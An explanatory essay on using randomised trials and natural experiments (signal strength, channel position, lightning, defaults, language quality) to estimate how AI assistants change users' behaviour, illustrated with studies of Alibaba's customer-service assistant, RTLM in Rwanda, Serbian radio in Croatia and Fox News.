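# Using natural experiments to estimate whether AI assistants change what people do

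## Why is it hard to tell whether an AI assistant changed someone's behaviour?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Researchers want to know whether regular use changes people, for example by making them faster at work, lonelier or less inclined to ask a colleague for help. Comparing users with non-users can't answer this, because people choose whether to use an assistant, and those who do already differ from those who don't. The best solution is a randomised trial, in which a researcher chooses at random who gets the assistant. When a trial isn't possible, economists look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people but not others to the thing being studied (the "treatment"), for reasons unrelated to how those people would otherwise have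 behaved. Economists have studied radio, television and social media this way, and the same methods can apply to AI assistants.

### The missing comparison

An assistant changed what someone did if she acted differently with it than she would have over the same period without it. In symbols, the effect on person *i* is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0), where Y is the outcome, 1 means having the assistant and 0 means not having it. What she would have done without it is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from the behaviour of other people, and the estimate is reliable only if those people are a fair comparison.

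People who use AI assistants often differ in other ways from people who don't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of those who used AI every day, 32% had scores indicating at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. But the daily users were also younger, richer, more often male and twice as likely to have a graduate degree. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar divide by education, with 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never using AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for the differences in their sample and still found odds of depression about 30% higher among daily users. They could not adjust for things they had not measured, such as earlier psychiatric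 diagnoses, and they write that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression.

A hypothetical example shows how large a gap can appear between users and non-users even when an assistant has no effect. In a group of 1,000 people, 600 are outgoing and spend 10 hours a week with friends, while the other 400 are solitary and spend 5. They all get access to an assistant that doesn't change anyone's social life but appeals more to solitary people.

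| | Outgoing people (10 hours) | Solitary people (5 hours) | Average hours with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | 280 | 6.5 |
| Non-users | 480 | 120 | 9.0 |

Users see their friends 2.5 hours less than non-users do, and the assistant has done nothing. The whole gap is selection bias, the part of a difference between users and non-users that would exist even if nobody used the assistant. In general:

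*difference between users and non-users = effect on the users + selection bias*

Now suppose the assistant gives every user one extra hour with friends. The users' average rises to 7.5 hours, which is still 1.5 hours below the non-users' average, so a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

A researcher who knew each person's temperament could get the right answer by comparing solitary users with solitary non-users. Surveys rarely record everything that matters, but with random assignment they don't have to. If a researcher picks 500 of the 1,000 people at random to get the assistant, each half will contain about 300 outgoing and 200 solitary people and will start out averaging about 8 hours. If a gap too large to be due to chance then opens between the halves, the assistant caused it.

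### Access and use

When researchers draw lots to decide who may use an assistant, some people who get access don't use it. In the hospital trial described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with free access to a chatbot before their consultation used it for only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being given access, whether or not people use it. A hospital can use that estimate to decide whether to offer the chatbot, but a patient deciding whether to open it needs to know the effect of using it.

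Getting from the first to the second takes one step. Call a person a complier if she uses the assistant when given access or a push towards it, and otherwise does not. Some people ignore it either way, and some would find a way to use it regardless. Access changes nothing for either of those groups, so the average effect of access must equal the share of compliers multiplied by the effect of use on them. The share of compliers is simply the amount by which access raises use, which economists call the first stage. Dividing by it gives the local average treatment effect, the average effect of use among compliers only:

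*local average treatment effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ change in use*

Two conditions have to hold: access must not put anyone off using the assistant, and it must affect the outcome only by changing use, an assumption known as the exclusion restriction. The lottery is an instrument, a variable that shifts use and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Natural experiments often rely on instruments that no researcher designed, and the same formula applies.

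The effect of use is estimated by dividing the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused, so a small increase greatly magnifies any error. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which access raised students' use of AI by 60.9 percentage points, making the effect of use about 1.6 times the effect of access. In the hospital, the multiplier is nearly six. If the offer of a chatbot reassures some patients who never open it, the formula includes that reassurance in the effect of use and multiplies it by nearly six. The estimate also applies only to compliers, the people who use the assistant because they were offered it. In the hospital, those who took up the offer were more often young, male, employed and on a first visit, so their results may not hold for the older patients who didn't use the chatbot.

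### Alibaba's customer service trial

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects from one large trial. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an assistant to a random 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer service agents. At the start of each chat the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Ni and colleagues measured use as the share of an agent's daily chats in which the agent sent a suggestion, edited or not.

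| Outcome | Effect of access | Change in use | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem (logarithm) | −0.082 | 0.254 | −0.323 |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | 0.228 | +0.184 |

The last column is the first divided by the second. The change in use differs between the rows because agents had no ratings on some days. Access cut the time needed to identify a problem by about 8% and use cut it by about 28%, after converting the estimates from logarithms. Neither changed how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

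The estimated effects of use are about four times those of access because access raised the share of chats in which agents used the assistant by about 25 percentage points. The estimates for use apply to an agent who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. Few agents made that change, so the estimates are extrapolated from a smaller increase in use, on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to use.

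Ni and colleagues tested the exclusion restriction, the assumption that access affects agents only through use, by looking at the 17.9% of agents with access who never used the assistant. If the assumption holds, access should have changed nothing for these agents, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect. This is convincing for speed, where the estimate is close to zero, but much less so for ratings. The ratings estimate for these agents is +0.039, almost the same as the +0.042 for everyone, and is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the full effect.

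Selection also occurred within the trial. The fifth of agents with the lowest ratings beforehand used the assistant in 39% of their chats, and the top fifth used it in 18%. Anyone who compared heavy users with light ones would have seen worse ratings among the heavy users and might have blamed the assistant.

Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised ratings in the bottom fifth by 0.81 points and lowered them in the top fifth by 0.28. There is reason to be wary of both estimates, because agents who land in the bottom fifth after one bad month tend to do better the next month with or without an assistant. Ratings of bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, so the estimated effect accounts for almost exactly the whole rise, with none explained by this recovery. The published regression includes no separate time trend for each fifth, so part of the pattern may be a rebound that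 would have happened anyway.

### Three different questions

Alibaba's trial concerns the effect of having an assistant at all. People often confuse this with the effect of using an assistant more, or the effect of the assistant behaving one way rather than another. Each effect has its own counterfactual (no assistant, less use, a different assistant), so estimating one doesn't tell us the others. For example, an assistant that flatters its users could leave them worse off than a blunter one would, but still better off than having none.

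How much people use an assistant is the hardest thing to randomise. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot conversation but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot. The paper notes that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, while people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. The second result is open to the same selection bias as any survey. It also matters which kind of use changes. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that lowered its target for employees' AI use branch by branch. Use fell, but almost all of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries, so the case provides little evidence of what cutting back on useful queries would do.

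Researchers can more easily assign how an assistant behaves. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analyses 11,273 conversations from a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked with a chatbot that affirmed them, contradicted them or did neither. People with the affirming version increasingly used it to interpret themselves and their relationships, while those with the contradicting version increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. The version people had changed what they used the chatbot for, which is one reason the three questions are hard to separate in practice.

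Even random assignment to a version of a chatbot identifies only the effect of deploying that version. It can't isolate the effect of a trait such as rudeness, because users influence how rude the chatbot is. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll trades insults with it, so the two have very different conversations.

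### What trials leave out

A well-run trial removes selection bias among its participants, which a survey cannot guarantee. Its main limits are who takes part and for how long. Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks and covered only agents with less than a year in the job. The day after it ended, the company gave the assistant to everyone, which left no control group. Such a trial cannot show whether agents learn from the assistant over a year or lose skills because of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in longer trials, control groups may secretly use AI and developers may update the model midway.

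Trials like these also assume that person *i*'s outcome, which Fresh and Shin write as Y<sub>i</sub>, does not depend on anyone else's treatment assignment. Ni and colleagues argue that this held at Alibaba, where agents worked independently and mostly from home. It would fail in a classroom where students with an assistant shared its answers with students without one, a problem known as interference.

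Another difficulty is that some people refuse to enrol in trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from August 2025 in which software developers submitted their own tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Among newly recruited developers, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 4%, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, but it thinks the true saving is probably larger.

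Trials that introduce newcomers to AI avoid this difficulty, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that their results apply only to newcomers, who are becoming scarce. The paper's own trial paid ChatGPT users to stop, so it could include only people willing to do so for $40 a week. A natural experiment doesn't require anyone to sign up, so it can cover a whole region for years, including people who would refuse to join a trial. But the researcher doesn't assign people at random, and has to argue from evidence that the event reached some people and not others for reasons unrelated to how they would have behaved.

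## How did economists use signal strength to measure the effects of radio and television?

People who tune in to a station differ from people who don't, which makes the effects of radio and television hard to measure, just as it does for AI assistants. Economists addressed this problem by using signal strength as an instrument. A hill between a transmitter and a village weakens the signal, so the villagers watch or listen less for a reason unrelated to their tastes. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used this method to test whether broadcasting kept Indonesian villagers away from savings groups, school committees and neighbourhood associations. Other researchers have used it to study propaganda.

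### From the transmitter to the village

Calculating signal strength starts with a transmitter's position, height, power and frequency. With nothing in the way, signal power falls with the square of distance, so a village 20 km away gets a quarter of the power that reaches a village 10 km away. Hills make the calculation harder because part of the signal bends around a ridge and part is lost. Engineers use a standard program called the Irregular Terrain Model, which combines the transmitter's details with a digital elevation map to predict the signal at any point.

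Comparing villages by predicted signal alone would be misleading, because broadcasters put transmitters near their audiences, and villages near a big city differ from remote ones in many ways besides reception. Researchers therefore also calculate the signal each village would get if the ground were flat, and compare only villages with the same flat-ground signal. Controlling for distance to the transmitter has much the same effect. Suppose two villages each lie 30 km from the same mast, one with a clear line of sight and the other behind a ridge. Over flat ground they would get the same signal, so the ridge accounts for the whole difference in their predicted signals. Researchers also hold altitude constant, because high villages get better reception and may also be poorer or more isolated. The remaining variation in signal comes from hills that happen to stand between the village and the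 transmitter.

### The two regressions

For each place *i*, let Z be the predicted signal, F the signal expected over flat ground, X other characteristics such as altitude, U the time people spend watching or listening, and Y the outcome. The first stage estimates how much the signal changes use:

*U<sub>i</sub> = a + πZ<sub>i</sub> + bF<sub>i</sub> + cX<sub>i</sub> + error*

The second stage replaces actual use with Û, the use that the first regression predicts:

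*Y<sub>i</sub> = d + βÛ<sub>i</sub> + fF<sub>i</sub> + gX<sub>i</sub> + error*

Once F and X are held constant, Û differs between places only because of the hills, so β isn't distorted by people's own choices about how much to watch. A researcher can also regress Y directly on Z with the same controls, which economists call the reduced form. If its coefficient is ρ, then β = ρ ÷ π. This is the earlier formula, the effect of access divided by the change in use.

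Olken's main survey covered more than 600 villages on Java. He measured reception by the number of television channels households could get, and compared villages within the same district. Each extra channel was associated with villagers spending 14 more minutes a day on television and radio (π) and taking part in about 4% fewer kinds of group activity (ρ). Dividing ρ by π gives an effect of about 0.3% less participation for each extra minute a day.

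That division gives a causal effect only if four assumptions hold. One is relevance, which means that the signal changes use. The signal did so in Java, where the extra 14 minutes was an increase of about 8%.

The differences in signal caused by hills must also be as good as random, meaning that, given the controls, places with strong and weak signals would otherwise have behaved alike. Researchers can't prove this, but they can look for evidence against it. Olken checked 24 village characteristics, including several from a census taken before private television arrived, and found that three were correlated with reception. The correlations faded when he dropped two subdistricts with extreme reception. Dropping them is not a very satisfying fix, but the results were similar with them included, and a separate comparison of places across Indonesia before and after private television arrived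 also found that participation fell.

The third assumption, the exclusion restriction, would fail here if use meant television alone, since a ridge that blocks television tends to block radio too, and half of the extra 14 minutes was radio. Olken therefore combined television and radio time into one measure of use. Attributing the whole effect to television would have doubled its apparent effect per minute.

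Finally, a better signal must not lead anyone to watch or listen less. This assumption concerns use, not opinion, so it can hold even if some listeners hear a broadcast and turn against it. If all four assumptions hold, β is a local average treatment effect.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government led a campaign of killing against the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, local militias and civilians took part, and at least 500,000 people died. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hard-liners had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence the station caused.

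RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in Kigali, the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott ran the terrain model for every 90-metre square of the country and calculated the share of each village's area where an ordinary radio could pick up the station. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 for individual violence. His sample was the 1,065 of 1,513 villages that he could match to census records.

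Mount Muhe stands in a region that was the political base of leading extremists, so a plain comparison of villages with and without reception would be worthless. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for distance to the transmitter and for the average and variance of each village's altitude, with squared terms in case the relationships were curved. He also compared villages only with others in the same commune, the administrative unit one level up. The regression was:

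*log(prosecutions<sub>i</sub>) = β × coverage<sub>i</sub> + controls<sub>i</sub> + commune effect + error*

Going from no coverage to full coverage raised prosecutions by 62% to 69%. Few villages had close to full coverage, so a more realistic comparison is a rise of one standard deviation, about 23 percentage points, which raised prosecutions by 12% to 13%.

After adding controls, he found no significant relationship between coverage and any village characteristic he tested. A more telling check used Radio Rwanda, the government station, which had its own transmitters and was much less extreme. If villages with good reception were simply more violent, Radio Rwanda's coverage should also have predicted prosecutions, but it did not. Prosecutions are an imperfect count of participation because fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone where the killing was worst. This would make the extremist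 station's effect look smaller than it was.

Yanagizawa-Drott then asked whether coverage in one village affected violence in the next. For each village he calculated the share of people in other villages within 10 km who had reception. An increase of 18 percentage points in that share raised militia prosecutions by about 48%. Coverage further away made no difference, and he found no such spillover for individual violence.

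Errors in the terrain model could make a spillover appear where none existed. If the model misjudges a village's own reception, the neighbours' reception may help predict the village's true reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a plausible size would produce a coefficient of about 0.16. His estimate was 2.04, with a 95% confidence interval that began at 0.53, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

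He used the estimates to calculate how many fewer people the courts would have prosecuted nationally had RTLM never broadcast, and got about 51,000, or 9.9% of the total. About 22,000 of these were in the militia category, 29% of all militia prosecutions. Reception in the militia members' own villages accounted for about 6,000 of the 22,000, and spillovers from neighbouring villages for about 16,000. Interviews with perpetrators fit this pattern. The political scientist Scott Straus found that radio had stirred a few hard-liners, who then went from place to place recruiting others.

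The spillovers also matter for the method. RTLM affected villages that had no reception but were a few kilometres from villages that did. A study that used such villages as the untreated group, without accounting for spillovers, would have missed most of the station's effect on the militias.

The well-known figure of 51,000 is uncertain. More than half of it comes from individual violence, where the estimated effect is significant only at the 10% level. The calculation also assumes that no other station or organiser would have taken the station's place.

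### Did reception mean listening?

Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott had no first stage and could estimate only the reduced form. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception at home poorly predicts listening. In Zambia and Kenya, men often carried portable radios to work in the fields. Most of Rwanda's farmland lies on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys, and Rwandans without a radio went to other people's houses to listen. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. If practices like these were common, listening varied much less from village to village than reception did.

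Danning also points out that 34% of households owned a radio although RTLM's signal reached only about 20% of the population. That is weaker evidence, because people could have bought their radios to hear Radio Rwanda.

If the objection is right and, say, 60% of people listened in villages with reception and 40% in villages without, the estimate still measures the effect of reception, an intention-to-treat effect. Because reception raised listening by only 20 percentage points, the effect of listening would be five times as large as the effect of reception. The national total would probably be too low, because it leaves out people who heard RTLM away from home in places the signal barely reached. Poor measurement of this kind therefore understates the station's influence. The objection would invalidate the estimate only if reception made no difference to who heard the broadcasts or heard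 about them. In that case reception could not have caused any violence, and the correlation would have to come from chance or some other difference between villages.

Danning also tested whether the reception measure helps predict which villages were more violent. Given two villages left out of the estimation, the statistical model identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time when it included reception and 64.5% when it didn't. Radio could still have had an effect, because a real cause can add almost nothing to prediction if many other things matter more. A typical difference in coverage changed prosecutions by about 12%, which is easily obscured by everything else that made one village more violent than another. Danning cites an analysis by Nyseth Brehm that found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing across whole communes. But comparing whole communes discards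 the variation between neighbouring villages on which the method depends, so the result may be distorted by where the extremists chose to put their transmitters.

Because data on who listened are still lacking, researchers can estimate how RTLM reception affected a village, but not how hearing RTLM affected a person. The village effect includes people who never heard a broadcast but joined in because a neighbour had.

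### Serbian radio in Croatia

When a signal reaches people by accident, researchers don't have to worry that the broadcaster chose its transmitter sites with those people in mind. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) found such a case in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, on the border between Serbia and Croatia, which had fought a war from 1991 to 1995. Serbian public radio broadcast nationalist programmes for Serbs, and some of the signal reached Croatian villages, where people understand the language. The broadcaster would have put its transmitters closer to the border if it had wanted Croatian listeners.

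The researchers took a portable radio to 139 villages to see whether they could pick up a Serbian public station, and computed the signal for a wider set of 417. They also surveyed 70 people on the streets of nine villages to find out whether anyone listened. Where the portable radio had picked up a station, 87% said they could get Serbian radio, compared with 56% elsewhere. Of those who could get it, 78% listened at least occasionally. The survey was small, but the Rwandan study lacked this kind of evidence.

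Serbian radio made Croatian listeners more hostile to Serbs. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties in the 2007 election and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the broadcasts changed the votes of 3% to 4% of the Croats exposed to them.

Villages closer to Serbia may have more bitter memories of the war, which could also explain how they voted. The computed signal was stronger near the border, but reception on the portable radio was unrelated to distance or to measures of exposure to the war. Controlling for distance and exposure did not remove the effect of Serbian radio. Hungarian radio, which also crosses the border but few Croats understand, had no effect on votes.

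DellaVigna and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with 80 Croatian students. Some heard clips from Croatian stations only, while others heard Croatian clips mixed with either Serbian public radio or a more neutral Serbian station. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs than the Croatian-only group, and the increase was larger among those who heard public radio. So public radio's nationalist content seems to matter, though merely hearing the former enemy may have played a part.

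### Fox News and the channel number

Cable television arrives by wire, so hills don't affect who can receive it. By 2002 the great majority of American cable subscribers could get Fox News, a conservative news channel, so researchers could no longer learn much by comparing places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the channel's number instead. The most popular channels tend to have low numbers, and viewers looking for something to watch often start there and stop before they reach the high ones. Fox News therefore gets more viewers where it is channel 25 than where it is channel 65.

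Fox News's channel number varied between local cable systems largely because of when the channel arrived. Cable companies were adding many channels in the mid-1990s and often gave newcomers the next free place, then avoided moving them so as not to confuse customers. Martin and Yurukoglu checked whether companies had favoured Fox News in conservative areas, and found that its position was unrelated to the Republican share of the vote in 1996, before the channel had spread. They also looked at satellite subscribers in the same postal areas, who see one national line-up. Fox News's local cable position predicted how much cable subscribers watched it, but not how much satellite subscribers did.

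The two regressions work as before, with channel position in place of the signal. In the first stage, each higher channel position cut average viewing of Fox News by 0.174 minutes a week. In the reduced form, it cut the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.027 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimated increase in the Republican share of roughly 0.16 points for each extra minute watched a week. The estimate falls to 0.12 when Martin and Yurukoglu also control for how much Fox News local satellite subscribers watch.

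Improving the channel's position by one standard deviation, around 15 places, raised viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. Each extra weekly minute raised the Republican vote share by 0.12 points, so their main result is a 0.3-point increase among viewers who watched more because of the better position. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points. When they compared only areas within the same county, the estimates were similar in size but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

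The 0.3 points is the effect of watching slightly more Fox News, not the channel's total effect, because the channel was available at both number 25 and number 65. The estimate also covers only compliers, which leaves out devoted viewers, who will find the channel at any number. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that compliers have weaker political attachments and are easier to persuade. This may partly explain why their estimate is larger than the one they get from simply comparing places by how much Fox News people watch, although errors in the viewing data would also make the second estimate too small.

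Multiplying the estimate is also an unreliable way to find the total effect. The estimate implies 7.2 points for an extra hour a week, but an hour is 24 times the change the researchers observed, and the sixtieth minute may have less effect than the first.

To estimate what would have happened without Fox News on cable, Martin and Yurukoglu had to build a model of how people choose channels and how their views change as they watch. In its simulations, removing the channel lowers the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect increases as the channel's audience grows and its slant becomes more conservative. These larger estimates rest on assumptions that the 0.3-point estimate doesn't depend on. For example, the simulated viewers always move towards the politics of the channel they watch and never react against it as the Croatian listeners did.

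## What could play the part of signal strength for an AI assistant?

An AI assistant has no transmitter, and anyone with an internet connection can reach it. A substitute for signal strength would have to change how many people use the assistant, be unrelated to how they would otherwise behave, and affect their behavior only through that use. The most plausible candidates are mobile coverage, default placement on a phone or search page, the quality of the model in a person's language, and free subscriptions. A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that used any of these as an instrument for AI use. The search did not cover work published only elsewhere, or studies using lightning, which economists have used to predict mobile coverage. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses a different instrument for ChatGPT use, based on the websites households visited before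 ChatGPT existed. Researchers therefore have to judge these candidates mostly from experience with other technologies.

### How a small direct effect becomes a large bias

A village that gets mobile internet gets ChatGPT, but it also gets social media and video, which may change people's behaviour too. Let Z be 1 in places with coverage and 0 elsewhere, U the share of people who use an assistant, and Y the outcome:

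*U = a + πZ + error*

*Y = d + βU + γZ + error*

As before, π is the first stage and β is the effect of use. The new term, γ, is the direct effect of the instrument: everything coverage does to the outcome without changing use of the assistant. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that γ is zero. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that coverage changes the outcome by βπ + γ. The researcher divides this by π and gets:

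*estimate = β + γ ÷ π*

The estimate equals the true effect plus a bias, which is the direct effect divided by the first stage. Suppose coverage raises the share of people who use an assistant by 5 percentage points and, through social media, raises the share who are lonely by 0.5 points. If the assistant has no effect on loneliness, the estimate should be zero, but the researcher gets 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 and concludes that using an assistant makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to be lonely.

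The same direct effect does much less damage when the instrument changes use a lot:

| Change in use (first stage) | Bias from a direct effect of 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| 60 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 points | 10 points |
| 2 points | 25 points |

Collecting more data doesn't help, because a survey of a million people would produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. The F-statistic, the usual check on an instrument's strength, doesn't help either. It depends on how precisely the researcher has estimated the first stage, so with enough people, a first stage of 2 points can pass easily.

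### Mobile coverage and connection speed

Phone companies, like broadcasters, build masts near their customers, so coverage isn't random. Researchers can get around this problem by using lightning, which causes power surges that damage equipment, making networks more expensive to run and slowing their spread. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) used this approach to study 3G, the first generation of mobile networks on which people could browse the web freely and watch video. They combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

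Their main analysis followed regions as 3G arrived. The average increase in coverage over the decade, 39 percentage points, lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 points, from an average of 51%. They then used lightning to predict how fast coverage grew. Frequent strikes slowed the spread of 3G, mostly in poorer countries, where companies have less money for surge protection and repairs. The lightning estimates also showed that 3G reduced approval of governments.

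For AI use, lightning would be a much weaker instrument, because it changes coverage and only some of the people who gain coverage take up an assistant. If frequent lightning lowered coverage by 10 points, and coverage raised AI use by 20 points, lightning would lower AI use by only 2 points. Coverage also varies less now. In Europe, average regional coverage had reached 90% by the end of the decade that Guriev and colleagues studied, years before ChatGPT appeared. The compliers would mostly be people in poorer, storm-prone regions who start using an assistant once a network reaches them. They would start using social media at the same time.

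Guriev and colleagues warn against using 3G as an instrument for home internet access, which their survey recorded. 3G also led people who were already online to spend more time there and to use social media more, so dividing the whole effect by the number of newly connected homes would greatly exaggerate what home access does. The same problem arises with an AI assistant whenever an instrument changes the experience of people who would have used the assistant anyway.

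Connection speed has fewer side effects than coverage if the delay is in the assistant itself. The closest AI example is *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studies how waiting for an answer affects users. Some of its data come from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and compare the answers. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so comparing fast and slow conversations would be misleading. For each conversation, the researchers instead measured how slowly the same models were answering other visitors that day, adjusted for answer length, and used this congestion as an instrument for the wait.

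Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from an average of 23.1%. This is good evidence that delay reduces use, but delay would be hard to use to study anything else, because a typical rise in congestion lengthened the wait by about 10% and cut follow-up questions by only 0.19 points. If congestion also changed a later outcome directly by just 0.01 points, the estimated effect of asking a follow-up question on that outcome would be off by about 5 points.

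A direct effect is quite possible, because answers on congested days contained less reasoning text and so may have been worse as well as slower. Chen and colleagues got almost the same estimate whether or not they controlled for the length of the answers and the reasoning, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change in quality.

They also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from a separate collection and found that congested hours had fewer American users and shorter messages. When they compared different models within the same hour, the difference in message length disappeared and the difference in American users roughly halved. Anyone using congestion as an instrument for AI use would need a similar comparison, since slow hours are often hours when many people want to use the service.

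### Default placement

A default assistant on a phone resembles a low channel number on cable television, because people tend to use what is easiest to reach. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured how strong defaults can be in an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users. They offered one group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% of the Google users in that group accepted. Participants could then switch back, but among those who had complied, Bing's market share was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

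If everyone who accepted made the switch, Bing's share after two months was about 37% of the whole group that received the offer. Few of them would have chosen Bing without the offer, since 1.2% of another group of Google users switched when the researchers simply asked them to pick a default. Of the people who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. The compliers therefore include people who discover they like the alternative and people who don't pay much attention. As with channel numbers, the estimate leaves out people with strong preferences.

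An effect this large would make default placement a far stronger instrument than coverage. But the experiment changed which search engine people used, and nearly all of them would have used one anyway. A Gemini button on a phone may similarly attract people who would otherwise have opened ChatGPT. Suppose the button raises use of Gemini by 30 percentage points and use of any assistant by 5. To estimate the effect of having an assistant, a researcher must divide the button's effect on the outcome by 5 points, and the result will still include any effect of moving the other 25% of people from one assistant to another.

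The button must also reach people for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. A study could compare owners of the same phone model who got the button at different times because of the order in which the manufacturer sent out an update, as long as the update contained nothing else that affected their behaviour. This would be better than comparing owners of different phones, because an expensive phone with a new assistant also has a better camera, and its owners tend to be richer.

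Search pages are harder to use because the search engine decides which questions get an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above some search results. The paper makes no causal claim, and the difference could arise because Google shows summaries for questions that are quick to settle. Even if Google placed summaries at random, they could reduce clicks among people who never read them, because they push the ordinary links down the page.

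Placement can also affect people who don't see the summaries. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared Reddit communities that Google's AI summaries could cite with adult communities that they could not. After the summaries launched, commenting in the citable communities rose by about 12% relative to the adult ones. A Reddit user without AI summaries could therefore still have found busier discussions because other people had them.

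### Quality in a person's language

Language models work best in languages with a lot of text online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) estimates that in countries where most people speak languages with little online text, the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower than income, demographics and other factors would predict. In a country where 25% of people would otherwise use AI, that would lower the share to 20%, a drop of 5 percentage points. This is the same size as the first stage in the earlier example, where a direct effect of 0.5 points produced a bias of 10.

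Comparing languages directly would be a poor natural experiment, because languages with little online text also have fewer websites, textbooks and films, and their speakers differ in many ways that a cross-country regression can't fully control for. Changes over time are more promising, and social media provides a precedent. Facebook opened worldwide in English in September 2006 and gradually added other languages. *Facebook Causes Protests*, by Fergusson and Molina, uses these releases to compare places by the share of people who could use Facebook in their own language. It estimates that having Facebook in their own language increased a person's participation in protests by 10% on average.

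Fergusson and Molina found no sign that Facebook chose languages spoken in places where protest was already growing. Before Facebook became available in a language, protests had followed similar trends in countries with many speakers of it and countries with few. Protests in a country also did not predict greater efforts to translate the site into its languages.

With an assistant, the equivalent event would be a new model that was much better in, say, Amharic but hardly changed in English. The compliers would be Amharic speakers who can't comfortably use an assistant in another language and start using one once it works in Amharic. People who read English well would have less reason to change how much they use it.

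The new model would also give better answers to Amharic speakers who already used the assistant, and this would bias the estimate. Suppose 30% of people use it before and after the new model, and the better answers change the outcome by 1 point for each of them. The average direct effect across the population is then 0.3 points. Dividing that by a first stage of 5 percentage points adds 6 points to the estimate, even if starting to use the assistant has no effect. The same advances may also improve translation apps, search engines and automatic subtitles, which would give people who never open an assistant more to read and watch.

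### Free subscriptions

Companies now give large groups of people free access to paid assistants. In India, a free year of ChatGPT Go began on 4 November 2025 and renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). The mobile networks Jio and Airtel have offered customers free subscriptions to Google's and Perplexity's assistants. In the United States, Google has offered eligible college students a free year of its AI Pro plan (Keverenge, *Google takes on ChatGPT with a free year of Gemini Pro*, 2026).

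In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, free access greatly raised students' use of AI, but the comparison group used almost no AI. A free subscription offered to the public would raise use much less, because anyone can already use a basic version of ChatGPT or Gemini free. It would mainly move people from the basic version to the better one. The compliers would be people who would claim the extra features if they were free but wouldn't pay for them.

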